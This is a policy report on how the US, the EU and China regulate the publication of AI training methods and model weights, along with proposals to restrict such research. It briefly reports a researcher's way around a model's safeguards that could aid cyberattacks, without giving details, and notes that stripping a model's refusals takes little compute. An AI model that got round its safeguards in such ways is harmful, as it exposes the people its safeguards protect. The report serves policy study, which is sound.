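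The smaller limits for whole countries have the same weakness. Through 2027, each country that was neither a partner nor under an arms embargo could import chips with a combined rating of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, not counting chips for approved data centres. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, about 340 trillion useful operations per second for each chip, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 68 days. BIS wanted this allowance to be enough for any model "short of the frontier". If methods became three times as efficient, the same chips could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

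### Whether the rule is still in force

Companies were due to comply with most of the diffusion rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Descriptions of the rule's status have differed since then.

*BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, published ten days later by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, described the announcement as a rescission. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, the web version of the department's press release stated that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version stated that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process.

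GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it no longer existed. GAO also held that Commerce's promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce disagreed and called the promise a statement about how it would use its discretion. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also reports that Commerce has not formally rescinded the rule.

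Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. An official summary described a plan to rescind "portions" of the 2025 changes and introduce a simpler system for exporting American AI. It is unclear whether those portions included the control on weights.

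The lawyers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some describe what Commerce does and others describe the text of the law. Classification 4E091 is still law, but it is not being enforced. A company that exports the weights of a large closed model without a licence is relying on the government's promise not to enforce it, and Commerce could resume enforcement. A company that challenged 4E091 in court would probably face the same obstacle as Bernstein, because a judge may refuse to decide a dispute over a rule that the government has promised not to use.

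### Official support for open models

The diffusion rule's exemption for open weights followed earlier advice. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, by collecting evidence and comparing it with agreed warning signs, and to keep the ability to act later.

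NTIA asked how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By that standard, a model that explains something available in any library adds little risk, even if the subject is dangerous. This approach depends on an accurate view of the alternatives, which change quickly. An assessment made when open models were clearly weaker may not hold once they are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

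The Trump administration reached much the same policy for a different reason. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as an asset in international competition, because American open models might become the standard that businesses and researchers worldwide build on. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models, and asked agencies to support open models by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. That help also lets more of them use published methods.

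The NTIA report and the Action Plan guided policy, but neither created a legal right to publish. The report gave advice, and the plan set out the administration's intentions, which it could abandon. By the summer of 2026 the government had shown that it could restrict a model quickly, though the models it restricted were closed.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the letter to a warning from Amazon. A researcher there had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models already on the market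 for months.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide, including Americans.

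The order applied to Anthropic models that customers could send questions to and receive answers from, but whose weights they did not receive. The government seems to have reasoned that letting a foreigner use such a model is a deemed export because it is like giving them controlled technical knowledge. Many developers argue that the technology never leaves the country and that the law should focus on the user. Reddie thinks it is debatable whether existing law supports the government's view.

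The June 2026 order also restricted hosted access to models, reversing the approach of the diffusion rule, which had imposed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs. BIS had presented hosted access as the safe way to share the benefits of advanced models, since the developer keeps the weights and can refuse a request or close an account.

Open-weight models remained exempt. A Canadian company that lost Fable 5 could still download one and run it on its own machines, where no developer could watch for misuse. Reddie attributes the exemption to practicality, because nobody can contain weights once they have spread worldwide. That is a good reason not to chase copies, but it doesn't explain why the law shouldn't apply before publication, when a single developer still controls the weights.

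If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 on a public website before the letter arrived, the published exclusion, read literally, would apparently have taken them outside the EAR, and Commerce could not have used the same power over them. Yet publishing the weights would have been far more dangerous than selling access. No court has tested this reading, and the government would surely look for another legal basis if a company tried to rely on it.

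The government loosened the restriction after two weeks. In a letter reported on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The list included large American companies and government agencies. The letter did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, a successor to the public model, while Mythos 5 remained closed to the general public.

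A broader approval system has since grown out of Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, which President Trump issued in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

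An unpublished framework is hard for a developer of open models to follow. A company that sells access to its model can seek approval, adjust its safeguards and limit its customers as the government asks. A company that posts weights cannot make such changes afterwards, so it must know before release whether the framework covers the model. If the framework applies to open weights, it will raise the questions about prior restraint that the Bernstein case left unresolved, and it will have fewer protections than a published rule would.

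### Chinese open models

In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, and the conflict turned towards Chinese companies, many of which publish their model weights. The September advisory that named six of these companies contained a warning but no prohibition.

The American government has less power over these models than over Anthropic's. Export controls restrict what leaves the country, so a ban on Americans downloading Kimi or GLM would need another legal basis. One possibility is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block dealings with foreign companies during a declared emergency. Reddie lists it among the laws that might apply to AI. But Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from that act, and in 2020 courts relied on the exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok.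 Developers would argue that published weights are information, which would start a new form of the dispute over whether weights are speech.

A narrower ban would be easier to defend. The government can decide what its own agencies run, as it did with DeepSeek's app in 2025, and can set conditions for its contractors. Such rules keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems without restricting what private citizens may download. They do little to prevent misuse, since they are unlikely to cover the criminals who would misuse a model.

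Sanctions would target the companies. If Commerce put Moonshot on its Entity List, American suppliers would need a licence to send it any item subject to the EAR, including many chips. Moonshot could still read Jordan's post on Muon and use Microsoft's LoRA code, because published technology is not subject to the EAR. A listing also would not remove the copies of Kimi K2 that people have already downloaded. If Moonshot did rely heavily on distillation, losing access to American models would slow it more than losing access to American research papers.

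Khawam also thinks export controls can still work against the risks of open models, but only at the right points in the process. The most obvious point is the supply of chips, since a developer needs thousands of them before it has any weights to publish. Companies can get around a ban on buying chips by renting them over the internet from a data centre in another country, so the debate now includes controls on remote access.

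The diffusion rule had already included a limited control of this kind. Some buyers of advanced chips in partner countries had to promise not to rent companies based elsewhere enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. But DeepSeek's main training run for V3, equivalent to 54 days on 2,048 chips, used only a thirtieth of the compute that would have brought a closed model under 4E091. A provider could have rented DeepSeek those chips without breaking such a promise. To catch a run of that size, the government would have to monitor many more customers, most of them doing something harmless.

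### What it would take to restrict a method

None of these measures applies to published training methods. The diffusion rule covers weights and chips, the June order covered access to two models, and sanctions on Chinese companies would not restrict published research. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is the only measure whose contents are unknown, but public descriptions of it concern models.

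Commerce could try to change this by adding a third exception to the published exclusion. The exception for gun files would be a workable pattern for weights, because a machine can use both kinds of file directly. It would not suit a description of GRPO or DiLoCo, which a programmer has to understand and turn into code. To cover such a description, Commerce would have to forbid an explanation, which the present regulations on encryption and firearms do not do.

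Such an exception would also have to apply before a paper is submitted, because the EAR exempt a manuscript as soon as its author sends it to a conference. Before submission, nobody outside the laboratory knows what the paper contains, so researchers would have to judge whether their own optimiser was efficient enough to need a licence, often from small experiments that don't show how well it works at scale. When Jordan posted Muon, neither he nor an export official could have known that Moonshot would use it on a model as large as Kimi K2.

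## How the European Union and China treat open release

The European Union's AI Act, like American export law, does not restrict published training methods, because it regulates products and not scientific papers. China has encouraged its companies to publish their models, but in October 2026 its government proposed export controls that cover some training techniques by name.

### What an open model escapes in Europe

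The AI Act became law in August 2024. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider is any person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the Union market, whether for payment or free. The provider can be based anywhere. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and charges nothing for its weights, but it becomes a provider when it makes them available in the EU.

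Publishing only a training method does not place a model on the market, so Keller Jordan's post on Muon and the paper that introduced GRPO would create no duties under these provisions, however much compute the methods saved. Companies that supply parts for high-risk AI systems normally have to help the makers of those systems comply with the law, but the Act exempts people who publish tools and processes under an open licence.

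Very small models also fall outside the rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Of the three models that strangers trained together over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below the compute threshold, and Covenant-72B used nearly five times the threshold.

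The provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties: to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that such providers also need not appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

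A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it, and its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data, for any purpose other than security, from people who want access. Meta's first LLaMA model would not have qualified, because its licence forbade commercial use.

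The duties on copyright and training content remain because an open release often reveals little about either. DeepSeek, for example, published V3's weights but not its training text.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can qualify for the exemption while keeping its training method secret, because the conditions do not require it to release the training code or explain how the training worked. The exemption also removes the duty to write technical documentation, which would have had to describe the training methods and main design choices. Unlike a closed developer, an open-weight developer therefore does not have to document its method for the regulator.

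### Either side of 10²⁵ FLOP

The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so it can exceed the 6ND estimate.

Suppose a European company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and releases it under an open licence. By the formula, training takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. With 9 trillion tokens, it takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. The table compares the two versions using the list of duties in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

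| Duty | 8 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
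| Protecting the model against theft and intrusion | No | Yes |

Any fixed threshold can separate two models that are almost equally capable, and the EU AI Act allows for exceptions in both directions. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results or how many businesses use it.

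Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Efficiency gains let developers train stronger models while staying below any fixed threshold. The Act's drafters expected this and gave the Commission power to change the threshold, naming "algorithmic improvements" as a reason.

The exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, because the reason for it does not address that risk. Outsiders can inspect a published model, which can replace some of the documentation. But publication does not make the model less able to help with a cyberattack, and it lets anyone remove the safeguards. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which can be well before training ends. The Act's preamble justifies early notice on the ground that the measures the law requires may be harder to take once an open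 model has been released.

Some of these duties are harder for an open-weight developer to meet. It can test a model before release as thoroughly as a closed developer can, but it cannot see what people do with their copies afterwards, so it has to learn about serious incidents from users, the press or the police. Reducing risk therefore depends mostly on what the developer does before release, including deciding whether to release the weights. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model above the threshold.

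### Research and modification

The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and it generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide hosted by Hugging Face (2025), distinguishes the exemption for research models from the partial one for open-source models.

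A university can train a hundred models to compare optimisers and publish the results without becoming a provider. If it then offers one of those models to the public for general use, it can no longer rely on the research exemption, but it may still qualify for the open-source exemption. A company can test a new training method privately without most of the Act's duties, but it must still notify the Commission if it is training a model that will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

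People who modify someone else's model can also become providers. Under guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025, the main test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. DeepSeek used about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to train V3 from scratch.

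DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5 per cent of the chip-hours it had spent on V3. Another company that downloaded V3 and did the same work with the published method would have made one of the strongest reasoning models of its time while staying well below the rule's one-third threshold. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 0.03 per cent of the chip-hours that Meta had spent on LLaMA, and removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold.

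According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who reaches the compute threshold has to document only their own changes and data if the original model is an ordinary one, but takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk if the original is one of those. The high threshold is sensible for the thousands of people who adapt models with LoRA, since requiring paperwork from each of them would not improve safety. But it uses compute to measure how much a modification matters, and R1 showed that a good training method can make that measure badly misleading.

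### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the Union or order the provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

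There appears to be no public case so far of the Commission using these powers against an open-weight model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

An order to withdraw an open model would have limited effect. The developer could take down its download page, and large hosting companies would probably cooperate, but people who already had the weights could keep running them. The European Commission has much more influence over a developer before release, especially if the developer wants to sell other products in Europe. It has less influence over a Chinese laboratory that gives away its weights and earns little in Europe.

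### Why China has encouraged open release

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, with their government's approval. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists what the country gains. DeepSeek's success showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world. Start-ups attract investors and staff by publishing strong models. They are short of chips and struggle to serve many users while training the next model, so it helps that people who download the weights run them on their own computers. The models' low prices also hurt the American companies that sell access to closed ones.

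Other governments have also built on Chinese open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model with some government funding, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen. Dawn reported that interest in Chinese models grew after Washington restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced systems in the summer of 2026.

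On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. In the second of his four views on AI development, Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He also called for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase about openness dates back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's kind of language model existed, where it referred to open-source development in general.

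### From public services to exports

China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, regulate the services that companies offer to the Chinese public. 張 explains in *中美角力｜憂技術外洩 內地擬收緊外國訪問國產AI模型權限* that a company must pass a government review focused on safety and preventing misuse before it launches such a service. The rules exempt companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They were therefore not written to control the posting of weights for others to download, although a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China needs approval.

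Open weights have worried Chinese officials less than outsiders expected, and existing controls may help explain why. Webster doubts that the government would restrict releases out of fear of dissidents using downloaded models. A dissident would need expensive hardware to run the best models at full capacity, and would then have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights.

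China controls technology exports under a separate system, which lets companies export some technologies freely, requires a licence for others and bans the rest. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, says the government lists the licensed and banned technologies in a catalogue. Companies may export anything else without a licence, but they must register the contract. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

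On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of those 23, 6 would be prohibited from export and 17 would require a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the prohibitions include certain tools for generating malicious code, and models trained on what the government classes as "core data".

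The entry on large models would require a licence for the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines how much each would cover:

- **At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.** This is ten times the European threshold. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
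- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. This test catches Chinese models more easily than a compute test does, because many of them are mixtures of experts, which take little compute for their size.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The ranking may concern overall performance, a specialised skill, the amount of use, safety or training efficiency. The draft names no ranking body, so this test could cover almost any prominent model.

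### Whether the Chinese draft reaches training methods

According to ChinaTalk, the core technology of a covered model includes its weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture design, and techniques for optimising training and speeding up inference. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, warns companies to check whether they are supplying any of these abroad, even without a complete model. A company that licensed only the training recipe for Kimi K3 to a firm in Singapore would probably need permission.

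Another entry covers methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, including ways to handle breakdowns, schedule communication and combine different kinds of chip. Google's later versions of DiLoCo address the same problems. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so this entry would not have covered its method of scheduling communication.

The draft contains a large exception for published work. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the controls would not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Open-sourcing a restricted technology for the first time would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says is issued almost immediately after the exporter files.

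The exception resembles the American exclusion for published information, but the two treat the act of publishing differently. An American researcher who intends to publish an optimiser can send the manuscript to a conference without telling the government. The Chinese ministry's offer of automatic licences for open-sourcing implies that it regards open-sourcing as an export. A Chinese company would therefore have to file before it published the training method of a covered model, and the ministry could object. The ministry's explanation mentions automatic licences for open-source release but not for a first academic paper, so it is unclear whether a company that published only a paper would have to file.

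Most academic work would not be covered either way, because a method tested only on small models is not the core technology of a covered model. DeepSeek first described GRPO in a paper about a small mathematics model. MuonClip is harder to classify because Moonshot developed it for Kimi K2, which was too small to meet the first two tests but might have met the third through its ranking.

The ministry presents the controls as protection against misuse and loss of control, which fits the ban on tools for malicious code. ChinaTalk interprets the entry on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. That interpretation is more convincing, because requiring a licence for a training technique keeps it from competitors but does little to stop criminals who can already download a finished model.

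### Is a restriction on open weights coming?

Webster concluded in August that the Chinese government had not decided how to balance openness against control. He reasoned that officials must have found the risks of the models released so far acceptable, because the government could stop companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. He thought that models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks might change officials' minds.

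UDN's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制* summarised a Financial Times report from July that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of model weights. Some companies objected that the stricter proposals would slow Chinese AI. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster discussed a similar Reuters report and suggested watching for laboratories that stopped publishing their best models and for open models with limits that the government had required.

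Both have since appeared in some form, although the government's part in them is uncertain. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. But Alibaba had also kept its best model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons. The companies may also have had their own reasons to be cautious about cyberattacks, since the security firm CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

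The October draft supports Webster's reading. Restrictions on foreign downloads would have ended open release, but the ministry instead promised automatic licences for it. The draft also requires companies to tell the government before they export a listed technology. This requirement has applied since 16 October and will remain until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies must register transfers of ownership and licences for use abroad, among other things.

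DeepSeek and MiniMax were early tests of the new registration procedure. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that both had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could already use their models, so the announcement changed little in practice, but it showed that the procedure did not automatically block open release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that the government is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

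The comment period ended on 15 November. In early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes to the catalogue as a proposal. A general ban on open weights looks unlikely soon, because China would lose the foreign users and goodwill it has gained. Refusing a licence for one unusually dangerous model seems much more likely, and an automatic licence would be easy to withdraw. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either.

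### What each system regulates

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | No limit on publication; providers without the open-source exemption must document theirs | Draft licence for the training techniques of covered models; published methods exempt |
| Weights | Duties on whoever places a model on the market, and many more above 10²⁵ FLOP | Draft licence for covered models, automatic for open release; registration already required |
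| Hosted service | The same duties for the model's provider, with further rules for some uses | Government review before a public launch in China; foreign access through an API falls outside the draft |
| User | Few duties, unless a modification uses more than a third of the original compute | Identity checks and monitoring online |

The European Union and China treat hosted access in nearly opposite ways. In Europe, the duties for a general-purpose model still apply to a company that keeps the weights and sells access. Under China's draft, selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an API is not a technology export, but installing the model on their servers is. These rules have different aims. European law is meant to protect people in the Union from what a model might do to them, which depends little on where the weights are. The Chinese draft is meant to control technology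 leaving the country, and API access falls outside it because the user never receives the technology.

The Chinese draft goes further on training methods than European or American law, but it would hold back only methods whose owners wanted to keep them secret or sell them privately. If DeepSeek files a new method like GRPO and publishes it, anyone in Europe or America can use it the same day.

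## Proposals to stop publishing efficient methods

The United States, the European Union and China leave laboratories largely free to publish efficient training methods. Some researchers want to change that, and their proposals range from tighter security inside companies to an international ban on certain kinds of research. The leading companies already publish much less than they once did.

### What companies already keep to themselves

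OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, though he expected that to change.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made internal approval harder to get. One employee said the company had stopped research that made Google's Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security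 flaws.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford University, shows a similar trend across the industry. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers revised their questions between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall.

Companies may withhold research for commercial or safety reasons, but which papers they withhold depends on the motive. A company that fears competitors will hide whatever gives it an advantage, for as long as the advantage lasts. If it fears misuse, it will hide what a malicious group could use, even if no competitor wants it, and it has good reason to share the details privately with people who study the danger. Google's reported behaviour fits the commercial motive better. It has delayed papers that could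 help its rivals but kept publishing new versions of DiLoCo, the method that most worries people who want to monitor large data centres.

### Securing what stays unpublished

Not publishing a method protects it only if the company can keep it secret. In their July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues work out what secrecy would require. They sort algorithmic insights into those that improve training itself, those that improve a finished base model, and those that make a model cheaper or better to run. Muon would fall into the first group, GRPO and LoRA into the second, and distillation into the third. They exclude weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, so their report mostly doesn't cover methods that have been published.

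Weights are easier to guard than insights because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. An insight may exist in code, in slides and in the heads of everyone who works with it. The most valuable insights are no harder to steal than the rest. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought someone could have leaked the idea behind the transformer in a conversation at a party. The researchers list 44 ways an insight could leak, and the 20 experts they consulted rated spying and careless talk as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

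RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole method. The report sets out five cumulative levels of security, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Main measures | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good security; access only for staff who need it | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of secrets, programmes against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but possible within a recognisable company |
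| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication | A different way of working, perhaps with government help and years of preparation |

The upper levels would change research as well as security. A team that doesn't know its colleagues' results cannot build on them and may repeat their failed experiments. Staff whose travel and communication are restricted could hardly take part in open science.

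Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide which insights to protect, because the choice also depends on how soon others would find an insight, what competitors are doing, and how fast the company thinks AI should advance. People who disagree about openness can therefore use the same framework, but companies have a stronger incentive to protect a profitable method than a dangerous one.

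Methods for improving or running finished models may need particular attention. They cost little to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen an open-weight model without paying for a large training run. A stolen pretraining recipe, by contrast, is worth little to a thief without chips, data and engineers, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. The methods that save the most compute are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous to release.

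### A treaty that would restrict research

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 under these rules, and even INTELLECT-1 would have needed approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

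A limit on the size of training runs would become harder to enforce if research continued unrestricted. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret run of that size impractical. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient every year, after two years the same 16 chips could match the forbidden run in about 81 days, and after four years in nine. The coalition would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers.

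That calculation assumes steady progress. A sudden discovery would be worse, because the coalition would have little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

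The draft would restrict research into training methods that greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly cut the compute it needs. It would also restrict distributed training that could avoid monitored facilities, and better ways to design or make AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Governments would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing banned research, and would be barred from helping others do it by funding, teaching or publishing it.

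A technical body would decide what falls under these headings. Every member state would send a representative to its Research Controls division, which would label restricted research either "controlled" (allowed, but open to the division's review) or "banned". The division could update the definitions as the field changed. An Executive Council would oversee the division, with the United States and China as its first members.

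Much would depend on how the division read words like "dramatically". For methods that laboratories have already published, the draft's wording suggests roughly these results:

| Method | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Restricted, since the draft names distributed training |
| GRPO | Probably restricted, because R1 showed how much it can add to a strong base model |
| Muon | Unclear, because estimates of its saving range from about a tenth to about half of the compute |
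| LoRA | Probably free when someone adapts a model to one application; unclear as a general technique |

The coalition could keep a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs it allows and exclude some of these efficient methods from it, although a treaty could not erase existing knowledge of them.

### Checking what researchers are working on

That list is also the draft's best means of enforcement, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Otherwise the coalition would rely on American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and track where they worked, on auditors inside high-risk organisations, and on whistleblowers, who could receive asylum and money. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred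 are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Small experiments would be hard to detect. The contest that produced Muon used eight H100s, half the number that the draft treaty lets anyone own without monitoring. Estimates by Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's authors, suggest that many other improvements needed no more. Under the treaty, a determined group could still invent such a method in private, but testing it at scale would be much harder.

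Barnett returned to the subject in *The Closing Window*, so the paper is a fuller statement of the same view and not independent support for it. He thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which is why he wants governments to act early. He also admits three serious weaknesses:

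- **Hidden state programmes.** A government that refuses to let inspectors into its military data centres may also refuse to open its classified research. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it had no secret programme.
- **Researchers who move.** Interviews and employment records are of little use if the people who matter move to a country that won't cooperate. Barnett thinks rivals might notice a government recruiting many of the best researchers, since there are few of them.
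- **Automated research.** If AI systems can do the research, keeping track of human researchers achieves much less.

Automated research may be the most urgent of these. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and that AI could conceivably make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027. If a treaty that provided for interviews with researchers took several years to negotiate, AI programs could by then be doing much of the research.

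Barnett recommends tracking AI chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, watching what models can do, and negotiating. Despite his alarm, he does not ask governments to restrict publication now, but all five measures would make a later limit on research easier to enforce. They would also be useful even without such a limit.

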